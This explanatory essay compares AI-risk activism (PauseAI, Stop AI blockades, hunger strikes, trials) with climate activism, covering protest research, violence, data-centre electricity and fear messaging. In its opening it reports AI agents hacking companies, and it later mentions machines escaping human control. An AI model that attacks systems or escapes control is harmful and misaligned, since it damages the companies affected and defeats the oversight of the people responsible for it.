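Two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind in 2023. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands signed up within days in September 2026, after AI agents hacked companies and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes a volunteer who had put her astrophysics degree on hold and helped organise an emergency protest after the resignation.

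Signing up as a supporter is much easier than joining a march. PauseAI's largest rally, on 21 November, drew about 1,000 people. If "tens of thousands" of new supporters means at least 20,000, no more than one in twenty of them came. Extinction Rebellion's 2019 protest in London was ten times as large.

Two weeks later, on 5 December, Extinction Rebellion itself marched against AI. It and a newer group, Pull The Plug, led hundreds of people from the BBC to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. Pull The Plug wants binding citizens' assemblies on AI, a demand that closely resembles one of Extinction Rebellion's three.

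The two marches had different aims, though. Pull The Plug says in its *About Us* that it opposes only "undemocratic control" of AI, not AI itself. Its invitation to the march listed surveillance, copyright, public services and data centres, and did not mention extinction. Some placards did ("Stop AI before it stops us"), but adding the two crowds together would overstate how many people will march because they think AI may kill them.

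### Blockades and hunger strikes

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), police offered to let them keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. The protesters refused, so officers cited them and cut the chains.

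That day was a Saturday, so the blockade may not have delayed much work. Even on a weekday, engineers can work from home while models train in data centres hundreds of miles away. By contrast, when Just Stop Oil blocked oil terminals in April 2022, some petrol stations ran dry. An office door is easier to block than a terminal, but blocking it is useful mainly for attracting attention.

Climate activists have since used the tactic against AI companies. On 10 August 2026, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reports that police arrested 13 of them after two hours. QuitGPT, an anti-AI group, organised the protest with the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that became well known for a 2018 sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office. One student organiser spoke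 of jobs, drinking water and bought elections.

Climate hunger strikers have usually targeted governments, whereas Reichstadter and Trazzi targeted companies. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, admit the danger and call for the technology's development to stop. He ended his strike after 30 days without a reply because his body was "beginning to shut down". Trazzi had found a short PauseAI protest too easy to ignore, and thought the way to pressure a company was to turn up every day and keep "actually being annoying". A hunger strike also needs a target who can grant the demand. A mayor can adopt a climate plan, but Amodei could stop only Anthropic, and he would expect its rivals to continue.

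### Using a trial as a platform

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She hoped to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a worse harm. Her lawyer subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify about the danger, but the court quashed the subpoena. About 20 supporters and one news outlet attended the press conference before the trial, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

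The jury convicted her in June 2026 on four charges, including interfering with a business. Her jailing drew more attention than the trial had. Democracy Now! interviewed her by telephone in her cell for *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* (2026), and newspapers abroad described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Most reports give her sentence as two weeks, though IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) gives seven days.

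British climate activists have used courtrooms this way for years, with mixed results and much heavier penalties.

| Verdict or sentence | What the defendants did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | An Extinction Rebellion activist glued himself to a passenger jet | One year in prison, later cut to four months |
| July 2024 | Five Just Stop Oil activists planned to block the M25 motorway | Four to five years, cut on appeal to between two and a half and four |
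| October 2025 | Two Just Stop Oil activists painted jets at Stansted | Suspended sentences |
| September 2026 | Two Just Stop Oil activists painted an Oxford library | Suspended sentences |
| November 2026 | Prosecutors accused five Extinction Rebellion activists of conspiring to smash newspaper offices' windows | Jury acquitted them |

*Judge issues protest warning as Paralympian jailed for plane stunt* (Gayle, 2021) describes the Paralympian's jail sentence as the first for an Extinction Rebellion action.

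Judges can stop defendants from using a trial to argue for their cause. In the Oxford case, Just Stop Oil (2026) reports, the judge ruled out two legal defences in advance and suggested that guilty pleas would let him suspend the sentences. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy* (2026) presents the November acquittal as a victory for using the courtroom as a platform. But the charge was conspiracy, and one defendant said there was no evidence of any, so the jury could have acquitted on that ground even if they disliked the protest.

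Protesters face consequences beyond prison. Index on Censorship's *Just Stop Oil climate protests feel the chill* reports that one activist had to pay £22,000 for breaching an injunction that banned her from the M25, and that another could not renew her house insurance. Stop AI's members have so far faced milder consequences, but a group with about 20 people at its press conference would struggle if it lost many members.

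### Do disruptive protests help?

Campaigners who defend unpopular tactics often appeal to the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and the other on climate, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022).

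Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, and the researchers varied only the description of the second group. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property or violence, people supported the moderate group more. They saw it as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

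Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same thing outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They used a nationally representative British survey of 1,415 people, questioned before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify with and support Friends of the Earth more. Social Change Lab, the research group where several of the team worked, had earlier reported from the same survey that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

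That is a small gain, and the protests may not have caused all of it. The study had no comparison group that had missed the news, and a United Nations climate summit opened in Egypt the same week, so people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the protests and the summit. The 2022 experiments avoid this problem because participants were randomly assigned texts to read, but they measured only immediate reactions to a few paragraphs. The two studies support each other because they have different weaknesses.

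*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reported six experiments on several movements. People supported a movement less when it blocked roads or vandalised property, and in five of the six experiments, support for the cause also fell. In a 2022 survey by Shawn Patterson and Michael Mann at the University of Pennsylvania, 46% of Americans said disruptive climate protests reduced their support for action on climate change, and 13% said the protests increased it. People are not very good at reporting what changed their minds, but the experiments also found that disruption reduced support.

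Both findings can be true, because a motorway blockade can make people dislike the blockaders, and sometimes their cause, while making a more moderate group look sensible. Whether the movement gains overall depends on which effect matters more to policymakers, and none of these studies measured that.

Social Change Lab's favourite example is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the group, and it announced that it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a prominent issue and so helping more moderate groups win policy changes. Gas prices were soaring that winter, though, which would have made insulation a popular subject without any protest.

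### What transfers to AI

These studies concern causes that most participants already knew about. A contrast effect requires people to recognise two groups and tell them apart. Half of Britain supported Friends of the Earth before Just Stop Oil's blockades. Far fewer people have heard of PauseAI, and some of those may confuse it with Stop AI. If they do, a Stop AI blockade could damage PauseAI's reputation instead of improving it. The researcher Anton Leicht similarly argues that a popular movement would risk associating reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

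Kaufmyn's jailing hints at how the effect might work for AI. Democracy Now! opened its segment with her, then gave most of the time to Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who briefs lawmakers. Leahy's demand that governments make building superintelligence a crime is not moderate, but he made it in a studio, and the 2022 experiments suggest that a group's tactics affect how radical it appears more than its demands do.

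AI campaigners have an advantage in targeting. Just Stop Oil's blockades mostly held up drivers who had no say in oil licensing, whereas a Stop AI blockade inconveniences people who build AI. That should cause less resentment, though it also gets less attention. Miller also thinks PauseAI's demand is easier to accept, because "we are not asking people to stop using energy", only asking companies not to build the next generation of models.

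Climate campaigners can point to flooded homes and polluted streets, but nobody has yet died in an AI takeover, so campaigners worried about one have no bereaved families to speak for their cause. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab lists five things that movements need: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and political opportunities. The article found that grievances about AI were real but scattered, including those of striking scriptwriters and a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. It also found no trigger event and no equivalent of Greta Thunberg.

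A resignation in September 2026 may have been the trigger. This fits the article's claim that such events amplify a movement that already exists, since PauseAI had spent three years preparing for new members. But the resignation had nothing to do with climate tactics, and this one insider's warning brought in far more people than any blockade or fast had.

Campaigners disagree about whether to seek a mass membership. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks the climate movement's variety is a strength, because groups with different methods agree that the world should stop heating. She wonders whether people worried about copyright, jobs or extinction could agree on a comparable goal. Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism for AI safety in 2021, expects passionate allies with a poor grasp of the problem to take over any broad coalition, and gives the argument over data centres' water use as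 an example. De Simone would welcome anyone who accepts PauseAI's proposals, but he is determined to keep AI from becoming a party issue, as climate change did in the United States.

Mass protest also takes many people and a long time. Extinction Rebellion drew on the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that no government in the original data had withstood a campaign that 3.5% of the population joined at its peak. In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people, or 2,400 rallies the size of PauseAI's largest. The finding comes from campaigns to topple governments or expel occupiers, and a ban on one kind of software may need far fewer people. But many in PauseAI don't think they have five years, and Miller's abolitionists took 20 to end Britain's slave trade.

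### Could belief in extinction justify violence?

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder and other crimes. They allege that he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

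Even if the allegations are true, we can't tell from them how much of the blame belongs to a belief about AI and how much to illness, because people in psychosis often build their delusions from whatever is in the news. But some campaigners describe the threat in terms that suggest self-defence. At Kaufmyn's press conference, the AI researcher David Krueger urged people to take non-violent action, but he also said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", and most people think it is permissible to use force against a gunman.

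Critics worry about a simple calculation. Eight billion people are alive, so someone who believes that an attack would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million may calculate that it would save 8,000 lives on average. The same reasoning would justify almost any crime, which is a good reason to distrust it. It also assumes that the attack would lower the risk. If the attack were equally likely to raise the risk by the same amount, it would kill its victims and save no lives on average.

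There are strong reasons to expect violence to raise the risk from AI. Killing an executive would not erase a model or what thousands of engineers know. It would give companies a reason to be more secretive and governments a reason to treat safety campaigners as a threat. Staff who feared for their families would be less likely to speak up, and Coxon's resignation suggests that their testimony is the campaign's most effective tool. Yudkowsky gave a similar warning in his 2022 post, and he and Soares would accept the use of force only by governments enforcing a treaty.

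Climate activists have had this debate for longer. The Swedish writer Andreas Malm defended sabotage, but not attacks on people, in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). Extinction Rebellion's founders preferred Chenoweth's research with Maria Stephan, which covered 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of non-violent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of violent ones. Part of the gap may arise because people turn to violence when their prospects are already poor. The 2022 flank experiments are more awkward for pacifists, since violence by one group increased support for another. But participants only read about the violence, so the experiments didn't capture how support might change if people feared for someone they knew or governments responded with new laws.

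The temptation to use violence may be greater for AI than for the climate. A few well-known people run the leading AI companies, so an attacker might think that killing one would make a difference, whereas it is hard to believe that killing one oil executive would stop global warming. Having so few targets makes it easy for campaigners to decide where to rally, but also for a violent person to decide where to go. Someone who expects extinction within two years may also feel that there is no time for lawful methods, which is harder to believe about warming that increases by fractions of a degree.

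In November 2025, Stop AI announced that Sam Kirchner, one of its founders, had assaulted another member who would not give him access to the group's money, and had renounced its principle of non-violence. It expelled him and warned the police that he might be a danger to AI company staff. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, and both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence of any kind. Kirchner disappeared. At the press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn used the livestream to ask him to get in touch.

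## How do climate advocates and AI-risk advocates criticise each other?

Climate campaigners and AI-risk campaigners share some tactics and a few members, but they rarely talk to each other. A philosopher's blog essay, *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (nescio13, 2026), describes them as "almost completely distinct groups" of scientifically literate people and calls their lack of interaction "very peculiar", but does not pursue the question. They rarely interact partly because many people in each group think the other is worrying about the wrong thing.

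### Deaths now and deaths that may never come

In *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, the writer Margi Prideaux (2026) asks whether fear of AI is drawing attention away from climate change, with people "being distracted by a scarecrow while an inferno devours the field". She describes her neighbours' monthly produce exchange, a few weeks after floods devastated parts of Nepal in August 2026. Some neighbours had been calling people in the region and getting no answer, while others crowded round a phone to look at a meme that gave AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. She points out that climate change is already killing people, citing an estimate of 96,893 deaths in a single year from just one of its effects.

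She also thinks the 10% figure comes from misreading a survey of 272 AI experts. They judged that many kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", which could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. She finds it galling that such harm sounds apocalyptic when AI causes it, while people still debate similar harm from the climate. The climate losses she cites, in the hundreds of billions of dollars, would already meet the survey's financial threshold for a catastrophe.

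Prideaux is right about the survey, but the meme more probably came from Evan Hubinger's post on X, which was about extinction. She grants that the danger exists and objects to how it is prioritised, but the certainty of climate deaths is not enough to support that objection. The toll she cites would reach nearly a million deaths over ten years. A disaster that would kill all eight billion people has the same expected death toll if its probability is about 1 in 8,000. The full climate toll is certainly higher, because her figure covers only one effect, but a toll ten times as high would raise the break-even probability only to about 1 in 800.

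In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends the principle behind this arithmetic, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the whole species: the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights.

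The sums leave out how much a given effort would reduce each risk. City officials know how to open cooling centres and issue flood warnings, and can start this summer, but nobody knows how much a given amount of work would lower the risk from AI. This difference supports Prideaux's priorities better than the contrast between real and imagined deaths does.

### Does one fear crowd out the other?

Prideaux's scarecrow is a version of the distraction claim, which critics of AI doom have made for years. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. Price attacks the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both, since the same regulators will have to deal with them.

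Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, along with 1,500 Britons. They assigned participants to read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms or five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the items would differ in subject but not in style. All participants then rated various risks and benefits.

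People who read about extinction became more inclined to think AI could cause it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not become less worried about present harms, and in the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those too. Only one result favoured the distraction claim. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

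The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A participant in an experiment can rate every danger highly, but editors, foundations and legislatures have limited space, money and time. A few minutes of reading in an experiment also can't reproduce the effect of months of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

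The experiments also compared AI's future harms with its present ones, whereas Prideaux is worried about the climate. Research from the pandemic is closer to her question. Matthew Sisco and colleagues found in 2023 that people who worried more about COVID-19 did not worry less about the climate, but that public attention to the climate fell. If AI has the same effect, her neighbours may care about Nepal as much as ever but talk about it less. Researchers could check this by counting climate stories, grants and bills before and after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026.

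### Do warnings of extinction help the companies?

Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, has called AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline". According to Wennerberg, Marx thinks the story exists to make tech companies' products sound powerful and their ordinary harms seem minor. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, is struck by how few journalists questioned Coxon, a junior researcher repeating warnings that others had made for years. He blames a myth the industry has cultivated about brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand.

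Critics disagree about what the companies gain. The *Nature* editorial held that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, suggests that this image brings regulation that rich companies can afford and new competitors can't. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that it misdirects both regulation and opposition. These accounts can be reconciled, since a company could want weak rules on bias and strict ones on newcomers, but a theory that fits either more regulation or less is hard to test.

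*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions whether talk of AI doom attracts investment, since ChatGPT's success would explain both the investment and the worry. It also cites OpenAI's agreements barring former staff from criticising the company, like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. The agreements covered all criticism, but a company that profited from talk of extinction would have had a reason to exempt such talk.

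Climate campaigners have some cause to suspect AI companies' warnings, because they spent decades watching oil companies cast doubt on the harm their product does. AI companies instead publicise the danger of theirs, which makes commercial sense. A dangerous AI model is presumably a capable one, and investors pay for capability, whereas warming the planet doesn't make petrol a better fuel. But critics can also use the warnings against the companies. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* uses the industry's own words to argue that private firms shouldn't have such power. Wallens asks why companies that fear extinction don't just shut their systems down. The chance that a machine escapes control doesn't depend on who benefits from the warnings.

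The companies benefit more from talk of inevitability, which discourages a ban, than from talk of extinction, which invites one. In *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"*, the climate journalist Amy Westervelt (2026) objects to talk of inevitability about both climate change and AI. She is angrier with moderates who call avoidable crises inevitable than with pundits who tell people to stop being alarmists. Her example is the claim that the world must pass 1.5 degrees of warming and remove the carbon later, which she says often comes from people who have a stake in it being true. She is probably too hopeful about 1.5 degrees, since even the lowest of the new emissions scenarios exceeds it. On AI, though, Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with her that people still have a choice.

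### The case for putting AI first

AI-risk advocates rarely attack climate campaigners. They mostly argue that additional money or people would do more good elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters in May 2023, just after leaving Google, that he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change", which he called a huge risk, but that AI "might end up being more urgent".

Part of the argument depends on the difference between disaster and extinction. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money, have looked at whether climate change could cause extinction. In a 2022 report, John Halstead tried several ways of modelling the direct risk of extinction and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000. Toby Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from climate change was higher, but still a hundredth of his figure for AI.

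The other part is about neglect. Governments and companies put some $1.9 trillion into climate projects in 2023, though much of that went to things like solar farms that earn a return. Charitable giving is a fairer comparison. Donors gave roughly $10 billion or more to climate work that year, while technology donors spent hundreds of millions on AI risk over a whole decade. If each doubling of spending solves the same further share of a problem, then:

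**effect of one more dollar = share solved per doubling × importance ÷ dollars already spent (roughly)**

If the climate received $10 billion a year and AI $100 million, to use invented round figures, a dollar would achieve a hundred times as much on AI, provided that the two problems were equally important and equally easy to make progress on. But some problems attract little money because donors can't see what it would achieve, and Hinton's own remarks suggest that progress on AI may be harder. He told Reuters that the remedy for climate change is easy to name, because people can stop burning carbon, but that it wasn't at all clear what to do about AI.

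Comparing the two risks by how quickly they arrive understates the urgency of climate change. Its damage arrives slowly, but each year of emissions adds warming that people can't easily reverse, so the chance to prevent that warming is passing now.

A deeper objection is that the dangers aren't separate. *Democratising Risk*, by Luke Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer, argues that researchers who assess one threat at a time are out of step with climate science and disaster planning. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction in a stable world, but a 12% chance in a world where harvests are failing and hostile governments are too busy to agree on a treaty. A threat-by-threat count attributes the whole 12% to AI, although climate change added two of those points. Cooperation between governments matters to real proposals too, since MIRI's plan for a worldwide halt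 depends on governments trusting each other enough to accept inspectors. Anyone who expects superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 can answer that the climate won't get much worse before then, so the objection is weaker the sooner one expects superintelligence.

Price's principle also applies here. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the climate is ten thousand times the aviation ceiling, and even Halstead's is a hundred times that ceiling. People who cite small probabilities of vast harm as a reason to worry about AI can't dismiss them when they concern the climate.

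### How much electricity do data centres use?

Climate campaigners object that AI data centres use a great deal of electricity, much of it from coal and gas, and this complaint doesn't depend on any view about extinction. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that data centres' electricity demand grew by 17% that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. Each AI task is using less power, but more people are using AI, and agents that work for hours need more power than a chatbot does.

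In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects data centres to use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the agency's forecast for electricity demand from all uses. The table shows both forecasts in terawatt-hours (TWh).

| | 2025 | 2030 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | 465 TWh |
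| All electricity | 28,200 TWh | 33,600 TWh | 5,400 TWh |
| Data centres' share | 1.7% | 2.8% | 8.6% |

The IEA has since raised its world electricity total for 2025 to 28,600 TWh, according to DevelopmentAid's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026). This leaves data centres' share at 1.7%. Some of that electricity is used to store files and stream films rather than for AI, but the IEA expects use by AI-focused centres to triple by 2030.

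More than nine tenths of the growth in demand will therefore come from elsewhere, such as factories, air conditioning and electric cars. If data centres' electricity were as carbon-heavy as the world average, about 450 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they would emit about 430 million tonnes a year at the 2030 level of demand, or 1% of today's emissions. Ten years of that would warm the planet by about 0.002 degrees. The internet's appetite for electricity, which Prideaux calls "ravenous", is growing fast but causes only a small part of global warming.

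Data centres can account for a large share of local electricity use. In Ireland, they used about a fifth of metered electricity in 2023. A utility that has promised power to a new data centre may raise bills or keep an old coal plant open. AI is also taking longer than hoped to offset its emissions by making energy systems more efficient. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that weak policy support is one of the obstacles to such uses.

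### Data-centre moratoria

Both movements could plausibly support a halt to building data centres. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked the US Congress for one, mainly because of electricity bills, water and emissions. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause the construction of AI data centres until Congress had passed safeguards. Sanders had been warning about lost jobs, power bills and machines that escape human control.

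But the two groups object to different things about the same building, as four possible outcomes show.

| Outcome | For a climate campaigner | For an AI-risk campaigner |
|---|---|---|
| A county refuses a data centre, so the company builds it elsewhere | Helps only if the new site has cleaner power | Changes almost nothing |
| A company builds new solar farms to run its AI data centre | Removes most of the objection | Removes none of it |
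| A gas-powered data centre opens for banking and video | A clear loss | Of little interest |
| A treaty limits advanced AI chips worldwide | A small gain | The main aim |

Most data centre moratoria are local, which suits residents who don't want the noise or the bills. But a local ban does almost nothing to reduce AI risk, because a model trained in Texas is as dangerous as one trained in Virginia. A worldwide halt would do far more, though companies could still improve their software using the chips they already have.

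In 2026, climate and AI-risk campaigners came closest to cooperating at street protests, where the Sunrise Movement joined QuitGPT and Extinction Rebellion joined Pull The Plug. Neither protest was mainly about extinction, so AI-risk campaigners who want climate groups as allies have so far had to take part on those groups' terms, which some, such as Minh Nguyen, would rather not do.

Contempt also makes cooperation harder. When Wennerberg asked at one of Marx's book events why extinction activists and data-centre protesters have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. The two movements also have different aims. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, prefers to slow development down and build superintelligence safely by about 2040, and regards giving up the technology altogether as unrealistic. Someone who has spent a year fighting a data centre may not see a person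 who wants superintelligence built later as much of an ally.

A smaller demand that might suit both groups is a law requiring the owner of every large data centre to publish how much power the centre draws, where that power comes from and how many advanced chips it holds. Climate campaigners would get the emissions figures they lack, and AI-risk campaigners would get the start of the inventory that inspectors would need to enforce a treaty.

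## How can people warn of catastrophe without causing fatalism or losing trust?

People who warn of a catastrophe want their listeners to worry enough to act, but not to lose hope and do nothing. Michael Mann, the climate scientist who called Bendell's paper "pseudo-scientific nonsense", thinks climate doomists cause that loss of hope. His website lists a July 2017 *Washington Post* article titled "Doomsday scenarios are as harmful as climate change denial". By 2021 he had gone further, writing in a book quoted in The Irish Times' *The New Climate Wars* that doomism "arguably poses a greater threat to climate action than outright denial".

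Mann is thinking mainly of activists. In *Urgency and Agency*, he told Barnett that many people who fall into despair would otherwise be the first to demand action, so polluters gain when they drop out. He recommends pairing urgency with "agency", the sense that people can still do something. He was more cautious in Harvard Gazette's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024), where he said only that doomism "potentially" leads to inaction.

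### Does doomism stop people from acting?

Mann is right only if doomist messages make people feel helpless and feeling helpless makes them do less. For doomism to be as harmful as denial, it must also reduce action by as much as denial does.

Some evidence links helplessness to inaction. Jennifer Marlon and colleagues surveyed Americans for a 2019 paper and found that those who thought climate change was out of human hands supported climate policy less and were less willing to take political action. Those who merely doubted that humanity would do enough were more willing. It seems to matter whether people think humanity can't solve the problem or won't. But a survey like this can't establish that helplessness causes inaction, because people who already dislike climate policy may find it convenient to say that nothing can be done.

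The evidence that gloomy messages make people feel helpless is weaker. In the experiment that Kopp and colleagues cite, reading about tipping points made no significant difference to whether people thought action would work. Although most young Americans in the 2023 survey agreed that humanity is doomed, very few planned to do nothing about the climate. People who deny that warming is a problem have no reason to support any climate policy, so doomism probably does less damage than denial across the whole population.

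Mann could rightly reply that a movement depends on a few committed people, and that a survey of the public would miss their departure. But committed people have also joined, including the banker Andrew Medhurst, who became part of Extinction Rebellion after reading Bendell. Nobody has counted how many people doomism has brought into the climate movement and how many it has driven out.

In *Action on climate change faces new threat*, a 2025 book excerpt, Mann and Hotez write that doom-mongering convinces "many would-be climate advocates" that action is hopeless. Their examples are hostile tweets from doomers, which show contempt for climate scientists but not whether readers gave up on action. They also stretch "doomism" to include "soft doomism", the view that cutting emissions won't be enough to avoid catastrophic warming, and apply that label to the scientist James Hansen. But Hansen wants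 governments to consider cooling the planet artificially, which may be dangerous but is still a form of action.

### When does fear lead to action?

Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, an influential account of why some of these messages work and others don't.

According to the model, a person who hears a warning first judges the threat, meaning how bad it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they become afraid and judge their efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who judge their efficacy to be high try to control the danger, while the rest try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting whoever raised it. A family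 told that the river will flood tonight will probably leave if they have a car and a dry road. If they have neither, they may decide that the forecasters always exaggerate.

The model therefore predicts that a more frightening message helps when efficacy is high and backfires when it is low. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published the largest test of fear appeals, combining 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. This small effect put the typical recipient ahead of about 61% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected if the messages had no effect. The messages worked better when they described the recommended action as effective and feasible, but they had some effect without this, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they backfired.

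A stricter 2013 review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok gave the model more support. It included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. Greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Few experiments met these criteria, so the result is less certain than that of the larger review. Both reviews suggest that telling people what they can do helps, but their findings differ on what happens when a message leaves this out.

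Davidson and Kemp, in *Climate catastrophe*, use the 2015 result to defend research and campaigning about worst cases. They describe it as evidence about climate messages, but most of the experiments behind it concerned health and safety. A smoker who quits lowers their own risk of cancer, whereas one person who gives up flying makes no measurable difference to the temperature. For climate change or AI, people also need to believe that enough others will act.

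A fear appeal, by definition, warns of harm to people who don't follow its advice. Someone who says that no advice would help isn't making a fear appeal, so the 2015 result can't show that such a message is harmless. Davidson and Kemp distinguish "doomists", who see catastrophe as unavoidable, from "risk realists", who see it as one possible future. They write that messages of inevitable calamity are "naturally far more likely" to cause fatalism. The model implies the same, but they cite no experiment that compared the two kinds of message.

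### Gloomy climate messages in 63 countries

The largest climate experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages and exercises or to a passage from a literary text. One message presented the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. Participants then rated their beliefs about climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about cutting food emissions.

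Finally, participants could do a dull task for the climate. On each page, they had to pick out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid to plant a tree.

| Outcome | Most effective message | Change from control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel close in place and time | Up 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to a child to read in the future | Up 2.6% |
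| Willingness to share information | Doom and gloom | Up 12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | No message increased it, and four appeared to reduce it |

The gloomy message increased sharing the most, but it was also one of four messages that seemed to reduce tree planting. Mann might see this as confirmation, and Vlasceanu and colleagues say participants may have come to think planting trees was futile. But the letter and an appeal to work together also reduced planting, and neither is gloomy. The four messages took the longest to complete, so participants may have lost patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other messages increased planting, though some of the negative effects remained. About half of all participants also finished all eight pages, so no message could have made them do more.

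The evidence of a backfire is clearer among people who doubted climate change. The gloomy message reduced support for climate policy among participants with low to moderate belief, although it still made sceptics more willing to share information. A campaigner who judged the message by how often people shared it would miss the drop in policy support.

Later studies have used different messages rather than repeating the experiment exactly. Danielle Goldwert, Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured public, political and financial support for the cause. The most consistently effective message emphasised that people can succeed together and that taking part feels good. It raised advocacy by up to ten percentage points, which fits Witte's model well. By contrast, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports limited effects from sending 1,654 American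 parents AI-written letters framed as coming from the future, even when the letters engaged their emotions. Those parents received a letter, whereas Vlasceanu's participants wrote one, which may require more thought about their own actions.

Hopeful messages can make people complacent. In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that good news about progress on emissions made people less worried, which weakened their motivation to do more. Someone who hears that others are solving a problem may reasonably conclude they needn't help.

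### What persuades people about AI?

Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 63* (2026) applies Mann's worry to AI, suggesting that "an IV drip of doom" may discourage the action it is meant to prompt. Researchers have tested several warnings about AI but have mostly measured worry and support for rules.

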